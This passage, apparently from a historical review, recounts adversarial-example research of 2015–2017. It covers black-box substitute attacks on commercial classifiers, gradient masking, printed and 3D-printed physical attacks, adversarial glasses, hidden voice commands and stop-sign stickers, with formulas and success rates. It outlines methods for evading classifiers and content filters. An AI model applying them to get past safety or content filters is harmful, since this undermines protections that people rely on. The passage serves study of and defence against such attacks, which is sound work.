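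These ideas did not follow directly from the fooling images. A fooling image makes a network report something that isn't there, but someone uploading pornography needs the filter to miss what the picture shows. The altered photographs of 2013 would have been better evidence that this was possible. Karpathy mentioned the same use two months later in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, where he imagined an adversary preparing a picture at home and uploading it to get past a service's "racy filters". Goodfellow's example of a spammer, from July 2015, was the least speculative, since spammers had been evading older filters for years.

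### Attackers' goals and knowledge

In November 2015, a group led from Pennsylvania State University replaced such scenarios with a classification of attackers. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) listed four goals an attacker may have, from easiest to hardest: lowering the classifier's confidence, getting any wrong answer, creating some input that gets a chosen answer, and making a particular input get a chosen answer. The ostrich photographs achieved the fourth goal. Fooling images achieve only the third, because they do not start from a picture of anything.

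Papernot and colleagues also ranked attackers by what they know:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The network, its parameters and its training data | Reproduce the whole system |
| The network and its parameters | Simulate the network and compute gradients |
| Data from the same source as the training data | Train a network of a common design as a stand-in |
| An "oracle", meaning the network's answer to any input the attacker sends | Watch how the answer changes with the input |
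| A fixed collection of inputs and answers | Study them, without choosing new inputs |

They borrowed the last two distinctions from code-breaking, where choosing the messages the enemy encrypts helps much more than having some old messages and their encrypted versions.

Their own attack assumes the second row of the table, so it is a white-box attack. It changes a few pixels a lot instead of changing all of them a little. Write Fⱼ for the network's output for class j, and t for the class the attacker wants. Each pixel i gets the score:

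S[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

A pixel's score is zero unless brightening it would raise the output for the chosen class t and lower the total for all other classes. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for the best pair, turns both pixels fully white and recalculates. It stops when the network gives the chosen answer or when it has changed as many pixels as the attacker allows. On LeNet, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Each image took less than a second.

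The attack was no more practical for an outsider than the 2013 search. The classification mattered more, because researchers now had to state which attackers they were worried about. The paper also brought the subject to security specialists, since it appeared at a European symposium on security and privacy.

### Lipton's objection

Lipton had already asked in KDnuggets, in January 2015, how an attacker would get the necessary knowledge. He agreed that attacks were worth thinking about, but pointed out that optimising an image for misclassification "requires access to the model". A spammer can send messages and see which ones Google's filter stops, but is unlikely to get hold of the filter itself and use it to compose messages that are as spam-like as possible and still get through. Lipton thought that anyone who wanted to doctor a picture precisely enough to fool face-detection software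 would also need the underlying network.

Lipton was right about every attack on a deep network that the early papers had described as a search for small perturbations. But his spammer can send messages and see the verdicts, and so has what Papernot and colleagues, later that year, called an oracle. Lipton assumed that an oracle was not enough. Those who replied to him were in effect trying to show that it was, or that an attacker could manage with even less.

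Karpathy gave the first reply in March. An attacker who sees only the class scores can still estimate the gradient, by changing one pixel value slightly and noting how far the score s moves:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone. The attacker repeats this for every value in the picture. The other method he suggested, trial and error, needs no gradient. The evolutionary algorithm behind the fooling images had worked in much the same way.

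Both methods need many queries. Karpathy's example of a typical input, a 227 by 227 pixel picture, has 154,587 colour values, so estimating a single gradient would take more than 150,000 queries. The evolutionary search ran for thousands of generations on a network that the researchers had on their own machines. The gradient estimate also requires the model's scores, but Lipton's spammer sees only "spam" or "not spam". A tiny change to a message will almost never alter that result, so the estimated gradient would be zero nearly everywhere.

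In July, Goodfellow replied that an attacker does not need to query the target at all. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so the attacker can train a separate model, make adversarial examples for it and use them on the target. This avoids the queries that Karpathy's method requires but creates two other difficulties. The attacker has to collect and label a training set similar to the target's, possibly tens of thousands of examples. The perturbation also has to work on the target, which the smallest ones of 2013 had seldom done. The researchers who tested this had trained both models themselves and knew everything about them.

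### Training a substitute

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, February 2016) combined the two replies by having the target model label the training data for the attacker's own model. The team, which included Goodfellow, called it the first "correctly blinded" experiment on adversarial examples as a security risk, because the attackers did not know the target model's design.

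The target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a start-up that trained classifiers on pictures its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits. About 36 hours later, MetaMind gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but did not reveal its design or parameters. They could send it any image and get back a list of probabilities, but they used only the most likely label, reasoning that a real attacker would often see nothing more.

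The attack begins with a small set of digits that the target has not been trained on. In the first test, the researchers used 100 digits to train their own network, called the substitute, and kept 50 aside to check it. They asked MetaMind to label the images and trained the substitute to give the same labels. A hundred images are far too few to copy a classifier, but trying every possible image is out of the question, so the attacker has to choose further queries well. For each image x that the target has labelled c, the attacker makes a new one:

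x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

F_c is the substitute's output for class c, and λ is the step size, here 0.1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses it to make new training images for the substitute. It moves each image in the direction in which the substitute's output is changing fastest, because that is where the attacker most needs the target's labels. The attacker has the target label the new images, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeats the process. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

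By then the substitute, trained on MetaMind's labels, classified 81.20% of test digits correctly. That is low for MNIST, where a linear classifier does better, but the attack only requires the substitute's boundaries between classes to fall roughly where the target's do. The researchers then used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, which they could inspect freely, and sent the altered digits to MetaMind.

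They also repeated the attack without any MNIST digits, starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The table shows how often MetaMind misclassified the resulting images at each perturbation size.

| ε | Steps out of 255 | Starting from MNIST digits | Starting from hand-drawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 13.64% | 6.81% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 14.86% | 21.27% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 50.28% | 74.10% |
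| 0.25 | 64 | 73.67% | 81.62% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 84.24% | 83.08% |

The 84.24% became the headline figure. The substitute trained on hand-drawn digits did almost as well by this measure, but it misclassified only about half of the altered test digits itself, so it gave the attacker fewer examples to use.

Papernot and colleagues described the perturbations as indistinguishable to people, but that is hard to accept when ε = 0.3, a change of almost a third of the range from black to white. MetaMind misclassified 13.64% of digits with the smallest perturbation in the table, compared with about 5% of unaltered digits. A person can still read the digits at ε = 0.3, so the attack meets the looser standard Goodfellow and colleagues had adopted in 2014. But it does not show that an outsider could find an imperceptible perturbation.

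The attackers couldn't choose which wrong answer MetaMind gave, either. As the perturbations grew, it labeled most digits as 4 or 8, whatever they had been. At ε = 0.25, it labeled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. This would be enough to get something past a filter, but not to make a camera system identify someone as a particular person.

### Amazon and Google

The version of February 2016 reports results for MetaMind and, more briefly, for a classifier of traffic signs, which misclassified 64.24% of the altered images. It has none for Amazon or Google. Those came in May, when Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the attack to other kinds of classifier. They found that adversarial examples often transfer between different kinds too, and that the substitute need not be a deep network. The final version of the black-box paper, from March 2017,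 includes all three companies:

| Host | Type of model | Error on normal digits | Training images for the substitute | Error on altered digits (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Deep network | 5.0% | Up to 6,400 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 7.8% | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Not disclosed | 8% | 800 | 88.94% |

The attack worked best on Amazon's model, the simplest of those whose type is known. Amazon's documentation indicated that it was a logistic regression, and after 800 queries a substitute of the same type fooled it more often than a deep one did. This fits the previous year's argument that shallow models are no safer than deep ones. Against Google's model, using 2,000 queries and expanding only a random selection of images in each later round raised the error on altered digits to 97.72%.

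These results are less alarming than the names of the three companies make them sound. The researchers had trained the models themselves, through their own accounts, on a public collection of handwritten digits. They had not attacked Google's search engine or any other product that people relied on. They caused no damage and informed all three companies. A stranger attacking a real product would usually know less about its training data, but the results with hand-drawn digits suggest that the attack could still work.

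Digits are also an easy case for the attacker because there are only ten classes and the images are small. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that larger inputs and more complex models require more queries. A company might notice thousands of odd requests, but the researchers pointed out that attackers could spread them over many accounts.

Even with these limits, the experiment answered the general form of Lipton's objection. Like his spammer, the attackers could submit inputs and see how they were classified, and this access was enough. It was still unclear whether it would be enough against a less convenient target.

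### Why hiding the gradient does not help

A developer might try to block gradient-based attacks by building a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking, and they showed in the final version of their paper that an attacker can get around it with a substitute model.

One of the defences they tested, defensive distillation, was their own. A developer trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of plain labels. This flattens the second network's outputs near the training images, so the gradients there become very small. The fast gradient sign method largely failed when the researchers applied it directly to a distilled network. When they trained an ordinary substitute and applied the method to that, the altered digits fooled the distilled network, because distillation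 had shrunk the gradients used to find its errors without removing the errors themselves.

Training on adversarial examples gave more mixed results. The researchers trained one network on perturbations of ε = 0.15 and then attacked it with larger ones. At ε = 0.4, the direct attack succeeded 43.29% of the time, and the attack through a substitute 71.25%. Access to the model therefore didn't help a one-step direct attack here, though an attacker with access could also train a substitute. When the researchers trained a network on perturbations of ε = 0.3, however, attacks through a substitute succeeded only 1.31% of the time at ε = 0.3 and 10.30% at ε = 0.4.

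This further weakens Lipton's objection, which implied that a company could protect a model by keeping it private. Every answer from a private model reveals some of its behaviour. Whether an attacker can use those answers depends both on how the model responds to the altered inputs and on how well the company guards the parameters.

### Popular Science and the US Army

The general press covered the black-box attack within months. "Fooling the machine", a long Popular Science feature from spring 2016, treated it as the first working attack of its kind on deep learning and the most likely kind in the real world. The magazine gave the 84.24% figure and said the researchers had built and trained the target themselves, but it didn't mention that the pictures were digits. It illustrated the attack with road signs instead.

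In two places the feature made the attacks look stronger than they were. It said the researchers had made the machine see anything they wanted, but MetaMind's wrong answers had mostly been 4s and 8s. It also reported that the white-box attack of 2015 succeeded 97% of the time by altering images "by just four percent". That attack changed about four pixels in a hundred and turned each of them completely white, whereas the feature's wording suggests a faint change to the whole picture.

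Most of the people the magazine quoted worked on such attacks. Doug Tygar of Berkeley, who had studied them for ten years, said the technique came from simpler machine learning and spammers had long used it against spam filters. His colleague Alex Kantchelian thought any system using machine learning for security-critical decisions was potentially vulnerable, and doubted that retraining would fix the problem. The only sceptic was Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, who questioned whether such attacks would work on a car's camera.

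Nicholas Carlini, also at Berkeley, described an attack on Siri and Google Now. His group and another at Georgetown University had made noises that people could not recognise as speech but that triggered commands in both assistants more than 90% of the time. A web page or radio broadcast could in principle play such a noise and make nearby phones open a malicious site. The noise isn't imperceptible, since anyone in the room would hear it, but the attack shows that researchers were by then testing deployed systems as well as models they had trained for the purpose.

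The US Army was also interested in adversarial examples as a possible threat. The Army Research Laboratory had sponsored at least two of the recent papers, including the black-box paper, and one of its researchers, Ananthram Swami, co-wrote that paper and the classification of attackers. Swami told the magazine that the Army used data it did not control, such as data from public sensors that universities had set up, and that an adversary could probably fool it fairly easily. The Army also planned to use autonomous robots and vehicles, and wanted them to withstand such attacks. A spokesperson cautioned that research usually takes more than ten years to reach soldiers. The magazine reported no case of an enemy using adversarial examples.

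Later that year, *Learning Securely* brought the results to a broad audience of computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, which goes to members of their main professional association. It reported that 800 queries were enough to fool classifiers "hosted by Amazon and Google" 96% and 89% of the time. It didn't mention that the classifiers recognized digits or that the researchers had trained them, so a reader could easily have taken them for the companies' own products.

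The specialists quoted there were more measured than the figures might suggest. Papernot admitted that not every adversarial example transfers, but added that for an adversary "sometimes just a small success rate is enough". A small success rate may be enough for a spammer, who can send a million messages, but is much less useful to someone who has one chance to get past a guarded door. Goodfellow said it was unclear whether anyone could use adversarial examples against self-driving cars, and concluded that a car needs several safety systems that an attacker cannot defeat all at once. Carlini complained that developers habitually add security after the fact, and wanted researchers to find the attacks before the software was running on billions of devices. Tygar was nearly certain that attacks would increase, but thought it would be wrong to conclude that machine learning was too risky to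 use against adversaries.

### Photographs and a commercial service

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., November 2016), from a different laboratory, addressed the two main gaps in the evidence, which were the use of easy images and of targets that researchers had made themselves. It used 100 ImageNet photographs that five published networks all classified correctly. The networks were VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet, a newer and much deeper design.

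They confirmed that very small perturbations made for one network do not transfer well to others. They therefore allowed larger ones, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale, more than ten times the change in the ostrich photographs. These usually made the other networks give a wrong answer too, but almost never the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted.

Liu and colleagues then tried to fool four networks at once. They averaged the four networks' probabilities and searched for a picture that this average would misclassify. The table shows the results on the remaining network.

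| Network attacked | Any wrong answer, picture made on one other network | Any wrong answer, picture made on the other four | Chosen wrong answer, one other network | Chosen wrong answer, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

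Pictures made on four networks needed changes of about 17 steps to get any wrong answer, which was less than pictures made on one network needed. To get a chosen answer, they needed about 30 steps. The three ResNets are closely related, so an attacker who has two of them already knows a good deal about the third. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 had no similarly close relatives in the group, so their figures are probably a better guide to an unfamiliar target.

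On digits, Papernot and colleagues had found that the gradients of the substitute and the target tended to point the same way, which would explain why one perturbation harms both. Surprisingly, perturbations also transferred between ImageNet networks, even though Liu and colleagues found that these networks' gradients were almost at right angles, so the most damaging direction for one network was not the most damaging for another. This finding also did not fit Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that different models learn similar weights. But the networks' boundaries around the correct class lay in similar places, at least in the slice of the image space that Liu and colleagues plotted, so a large enough step out of one network's region usually left the others' regions too.

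The last test was against Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. Clarifai had trained its own model on its own data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. The researchers sent it pictures they had made with the published networks, without first querying it to train a substitute. Clarifai gave suitable labels to all 100 original photographs. Of the pictures made on VGG-16 alone and aimed at a chosen wrong answer, 57% got labels unrelated to their true content and 2% got labels close to the chosen answer. For those made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%.

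In one successful attack, Clarifai labelled a photograph of rose hips, altered towards "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". In another, it identified a pug altered towards "sea lion" as a seal in the ocean. Clarifai's labels did not match ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge which ones were unrelated to the original picture or close to the target. This makes the percentages less exact than those for the five networks. The perturbations were large, with average changes of about 23 to 31 steps, close to the size that people could see on the screen in the 2018 experiment with briefly shown pictures.

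This test contradicted Lipton's claim that an attacker needs the model, because the researchers fooled Clarifai's commercial model while knowing almost nothing about it. It was still unknown whether an outsider could do the same with a change too small to see. The researchers also had the advantage of sending Clarifai the altered pixels directly as a file, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do.

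## Does the effect survive in the physical world?

A car or a security gate takes its input from a camera, and an attacker can usually change only what is in front of the camera. The researchers who fooled MetaMind and Clarifai avoided this limit by uploading image files directly. In the summer of 2016, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues wrote in *Hidden Voice Commands* that they knew of nobody who had made a harmless-looking object that a classifier would get wrong in a photograph.

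### The camera objection

Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, told Popular Science that spring why she doubted the threat such attacks posed to driverless cars. An attacker could either feed an altered picture straight into the car's image system or alter a real road sign. An attacker who controlled the camera's feed would not need a subtle perturbation. "You can just show it a stop sign," she said. If the attacker had to alter the sign itself, in her view, the low-resolution cameras in cars would probably not pick up such slight distortions.

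Her point about the feed applies to cars but not to websites, where anyone can upload an altered file, as in Karpathy's example of getting a picture past a content filter.

Her doubt about paint seemed reasonable because the changes were so small. The ostrich photographs had changed by less than two steps out of 255 on average, and the panda's perturbation was about as small as an image file can store. A printer reproduces colours inexactly, the light varies, the lens blurs and the sensor adds noise. Blur harms the attack because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels out a fine pattern of increases and decreases in their values.

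### Printed pictures and a phone

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio put this to the test in July 2016. They attacked Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and used its gradients to alter pictures in three ways. One was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by ε in a single step. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

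x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and between black and white. The iterative least-likely class method also takes small steps, but it moves the picture towards the class the classifier considers least probable. It therefore tends to cause gross errors, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane, whereas the other two methods may only make the classifier confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

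The researchers printed altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone. A program used printed QR codes to find each picture in the photograph, straighten it, crop it and resize it to its original dimensions. Inception then classified the result.

The table gives the percentage of randomly chosen pictures that Inception classified correctly. The last column gives what the researchers called the destruction rate. This is the share of pictures that Inception got right again after they were printed and photographed, counting only those it had got right before the alteration and wrong afterwards.

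| Method and ε (steps out of 255) | Altered file | Photo of unaltered print | Photo of altered print | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 8 | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, 8 | 26.5% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
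| Least-likely class, 8 | 0.0% | 76.5% | 69.6% | 86.3% |

Printing and photographing the images made almost no difference to how often the fast method at 16 steps fooled Inception. Inception classified about 80% of the unaltered prints correctly, and its accuracy was 43 percentage points lower on the altered ones. The least-likely class method at 8 steps fooled Inception on every file, the best result of any method, but it was the least effective on prints, lowering accuracy by only 7 points.

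Kurakin and his colleagues suggested that the iterative methods exploit subtler patterns, which a camera is more likely to destroy. To check this, they altered 1,000 pictures and then made simple changes to the files. Changing brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and less than 20% of the least-likely class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks. This supports the physical reasoning behind the camera objection, since blur damages fine patterns that a uniform change in brightness leaves intact.

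An attacker would not choose pictures at random, so the researchers also selected pictures that Inception classified correctly before the alteration and misclassified with high confidence afterwards. With the fast method at 16 steps, Inception classified 5.1% of the photographed prints correctly. With the basic iterative method at 16 steps, however, it classified 60.0% correctly, compared with 49.0% for random pictures, so a very confident error on the file did not guarantee that the attack would survive printing.

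Bishop's doubt was therefore justified for the subtlest perturbations but not for all of them. The ones that survived best changed nearly every pixel value by 16 steps, about nine times the average change in the ostrich photographs.

The setting was also easy for the attacker. The researchers knew everything about the model, and the camera faced a flat sheet of paper. They did not measure the effect of turning the sheet or moving the camera away from it. Although the least-likely class method aims at a particular answer, the researchers counted any wrong answer as a success in their tables. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, concluded that the prints seemed to work only when lighting, distance and angle varied little. It still credited the experiment with helping to start the discussion of physical attacks.

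### How readers took the result in 2016

That summer, Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* reported that the changes were invisible to the human eye and that, in up to 97% of cases, the right answer was not even among the algorithm's five best guesses. The paper's tables contain no such result. In the attack's best case, with selected pictures and the fast method at 16 steps, the right class was missing from the five best guesses for 60.6% of the photographed prints, compared with 32.3% for random pictures. The number 97.0% appears twice in the results for photographs, but both times it is the share for which the right class was among the five best guesses, so the magazine may have misread it as the share for which the right class was missing.

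The article mentioned that more visible changes tended to work better, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the changes were invisible. It also quoted Goodfellow imagining a cheque that looks like it is for $100 but that a cash machine reads as $1,000. The cash machine fits the experiment better than the self-driving car the article also mentioned, because a cheque is flat and the machine scans it from a fixed position.

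Lindsey Kuper, who came to the subject from programming languages research, was more careful. She discussed the paper in a September 2016 post on her blog, decomposition.al, titled *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*. She had expected real-world noise to interfere with such fine changes, and she was delighted that the researchers had used the kind of printer and phone her readers had nearby. But she noted that all three methods require the model's weights. She thought the low transfer rates that Szegedy and colleagues had found between models trained on separate halves of MNIST might satisfy plenty of attackers, but that an outsider would struggle to collect training data that close to a commercial system's.

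Kuper also noticed that the pictures that best kept their adversarial effect when printed and photographed were the ones most obviously different from the originals, though a bird altered by the fast method still looks like a bird, only noisier. She asked whether a photographed print got the same wrong answer as the altered file, a question the paper did not answer. The answer matters to anyone who needs the classifier to make a particular mistake.

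Kuper updated the post within two months, after learning of the black-box attack on MetaMind, which removed much of her doubt about access. Kurakin and his colleagues had also added an experiment in which printed images designed to fool Inception also fooled an open-source phone app that used a differently trained model. Kuper wrote that she was "a bit stunned" by how fast the field was moving.

### Spectacle frames

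Her update also mentioned an October 2016 attack on face recognition. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed the perturbation in plain view on the frames of a pair of glasses. They wanted their attacks to be inconspicuous, which they defined as either imperceptible or natural-looking enough that nobody would recognize them as attacks. A wearer could then blame the system's failure on chance.

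The method began with the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used, confined to the area of the frames. The researchers looked for one pattern that worked on several photographs of the same person, since nobody holds their head in exactly the same position twice. They also favoured smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels and colours that a printer can reproduce. For the colours they added a penalty, the non-printability score:

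NPS = Σ over colours p̂ in the pattern of Π over printable colours p′ of |p̂ − p′|

A colour in the pattern that matches any printable colour adds nothing to the penalty, because one factor in its product is zero. A colour far from every printable colour adds a large amount, so the search avoids it.

For the physical tests, the researchers adapted an existing face-recognition network to two groups of people, one of ten and one of 143. Both groups included the three researchers who wore the glasses. All three avoided being recognised as themselves at least 80% of the time. Their success at passing for a particular person varied widely. A white man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, and a South Asian woman passed for a Middle Eastern man in 88%, but a Middle Eastern man passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

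Boing Boing (2016) reported that such glasses cost 22 cents a pair and could fool "industrial-strength" systems, including Alibaba's face-based payment service, with up to 100% success. The researchers did attack a commercial system without knowing its internals, but the success rates for people wearing the glasses came from networks they had trained themselves and could inspect. A computer had calculated the pattern on the frames from the network's gradients, but *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems* (2016), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, described them as printed with elements of other people's faces, which makes the attack sound like an ordinary disguise.

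The experiment went further than the tests with printed pages in one respect, because the altered object was on a living person who could move. But the subjects posed for portraits taken from the front, in fairly stable conditions.

### Hidden voice commands

Carlini and colleagues attacked speech recognition, where the input also has to pass through the physical world, as sound travelling from a loudspeaker through a room to a microphone. In their black-box attack, they knew nothing about the internals of the phone's speech recogniser. They reduced a spoken command to the acoustic features that such systems typically use, mainly the dominant frequencies in short slices of sound. Then they turned these features back into audio, which discarded much of what a human listener relies on. They kept more detail if the phone no longer recognised the result, and less if people still understood it.

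The researchers played the commands, with background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall, to an Android phone and an iPhone about three metres away. Both phones ran Google's speech recognition. Paid online workers transcribed the same kinds of recording.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
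| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" almost every time, while most people did not. "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because people understood the distorted version more than twice as often as the phones did. Carlini had told Popular Science that the success rate was above 90%, but only "OK Google" reached that level in this test. When the group had full knowledge of a recogniser, it could make commands that listeners did not understand at all. The phones stopped responding when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, so an attacker has to get close or have a nearby device play the sound.

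Unlike the altered photographs of 2013, in which a bus still looked like a bus, these noises no longer sound like speech when the command is successfully hidden. That makes them more like fooling images, except that they have a practical use for an attacker.

### What became of imperceptibility

The 2016 demonstrations each gave up some of the imperceptibility that had made the 2013 result surprising. The most durable prints looked grainy, the glasses were easy to see, and anyone in the room could hear the voice commands. This matters less for security than it seems, because people often ignore odd glasses and background noise.

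An experiment on a physical attack has to show that people don't become suspicious, and researchers can only find that out by asking or watching them. The size of a perturbation in pixel steps is easier to measure. Physical attacks are also weaker evidence for the perception reading, because if people can see the pattern on the glasses, the network's mistake does not depend on anything hidden from them. The mistake shows that the network gives the pattern far too much weight, which is closer to what the fooling images had shown.

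### Signs seen from a moving car

A print held in front of a phone is a poor model of a road sign, which a car approaches from far away. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this difference was decisive. They attacked YOLO, a widely used detector. A detector has to find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each, whereas a classifier only labels a picture it is given.

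The researchers photographed stop signs from a car and cropped the pictures to the sign. They altered the pictures with the fast method, an iterative method and the L-BFGS search of 2013, then printed them on A4 paper. They deliberately made the changes large, up to 51 steps with the fast method. They then photographed the prints from half a metre and from one and a half metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

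| Alteration | Signs detected from 0.5 m | Signs detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% |
| Fast | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

From half a metre, the iterative and L-BFGS alterations cut the detection rate roughly in half. From one and a half metres, none of the three alterations reduced detection. Lu and colleagues explained that the pattern was so fine that it disappeared with distance. A car that took a majority vote over many frames would therefore still detect the sign.

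They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a stop sign, to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. In the laboratory, it labelled another altered sign a toilet, but only from about 20 centimetres away and at one angle.

The experiment had weaknesses that favoured the detector. From the greater distance, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack could not lower the rate much further. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it also targeted irrelevant outputs, such as the coordinates of the boxes. Distance also did not weaken every pattern. When they used the fast method to fool a separate classifier of traffic signs, it produced a coarser pattern, and YOLO detected only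 7% of those signs from one and a half metres, against 30% of the unaltered ones. Each pattern seems to work best within a certain range of distances.

None of the tested attacks had been designed to work at several distances, so the results could not show that such an attack was impossible. The paper's conclusion was more cautious than its title. It left open whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

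### A turtle classified as a rifle

OpenAI responded within weeks with a picture of a cat that a classifier got wrong at many sizes. The fur was slightly blurred in a way most people would probably not notice. A second picture also fooled the classifier when rotated, but it had obvious marks. Anish Athalye, who had made the pictures, then worked with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to extend the method to solid objects.

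Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of searching for a picture that fools the classifier as it stands, the attacker searches for one that does so on average after all the changes it is likely to undergo. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered version and l for the wrong class the attacker wants. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change in the light, drawn from a chosen range T. The attacker then solves:

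maximise E over t in T of [log P(l | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

E is the average over the transformations. The first term rewards a high probability of the wrong class. The other term, weighted by λ, penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour system in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. At every step, the computer draws a new batch of random transformations, calculates the gradient through each one and adjusts the picture using the average gradient.

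For a solid object, x is the coloured surface, and the transformation is drawing it on a screen as part of the object, seen from some angle and distance. To prepare for the real world, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, lighting and a 3-D printer's inaccurate colours.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests of 1,000 altered flat images on Inception v3, each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen for 96.4% of the transformed versions, and for 83.4% in a similar test of 200 simulated solid objects. The researchers also 3D-printed an altered turtle and baseball and photographed each 100 times from various angles. Inception labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and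 a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered copies of both objects correctly every time. After "rifle", the most common wrong label for the turtle was "revolver", so even the misses were often close to the target.

This shows that a perturbation doesn't need one carefully chosen position to work. *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, said such attacks had been seen as a curiosity largely because researchers had usually managed to carry them out only with flat pictures.

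But making the examples robust to a wider range of transformations generally required larger perturbations, and solid objects required larger ones than flat pictures did. Athalye and colleagues wrote that many of their examples were imperceptibly different from the originals, but that others had noticeable changes. The attack also needed full access to the classifier. According to Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world*, Athalye planned to try models unknown to the attacker next.

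### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, argued that a perturbation in the real world can only be so subtle, because a camera has to register it. They therefore altered road signs in ways that were visible but looked like ordinary graffiti, which most people ignore.

Their method also averages over many views, but it uses real photographs of signs at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. A mask confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker cannot alter the trees and sky behind it. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign, favoring changes to as few pixels as possible. This revealed where the classifier was most sensitive, and they put the stickers there. They also used the non-printability score that Sharif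 and colleagues devised.

They tried to make two classifiers classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One was trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving tests, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame.

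| Alteration and classifier | Chosen answer, stationary | Chosen answer, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Poster of a faded-looking sign, American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti, American | 66.67% | – |
| Black and white stickers, American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers, German | 80% | 87.5% |

These results are much harder to dismiss than one misread frame, because a majority vote over the frames would also have given the wrong speed limit. But the American classifier's margins were sometimes small. From one position, it gave a 39% probability to a speed limit of 45 and 30% to a stop sign.

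The greater weakness was that the researchers had cropped the sign out of every image by hand before classifying it, and a car has no one to do this. In October 2017 the Illinois group ran YOLO and another common detector, Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

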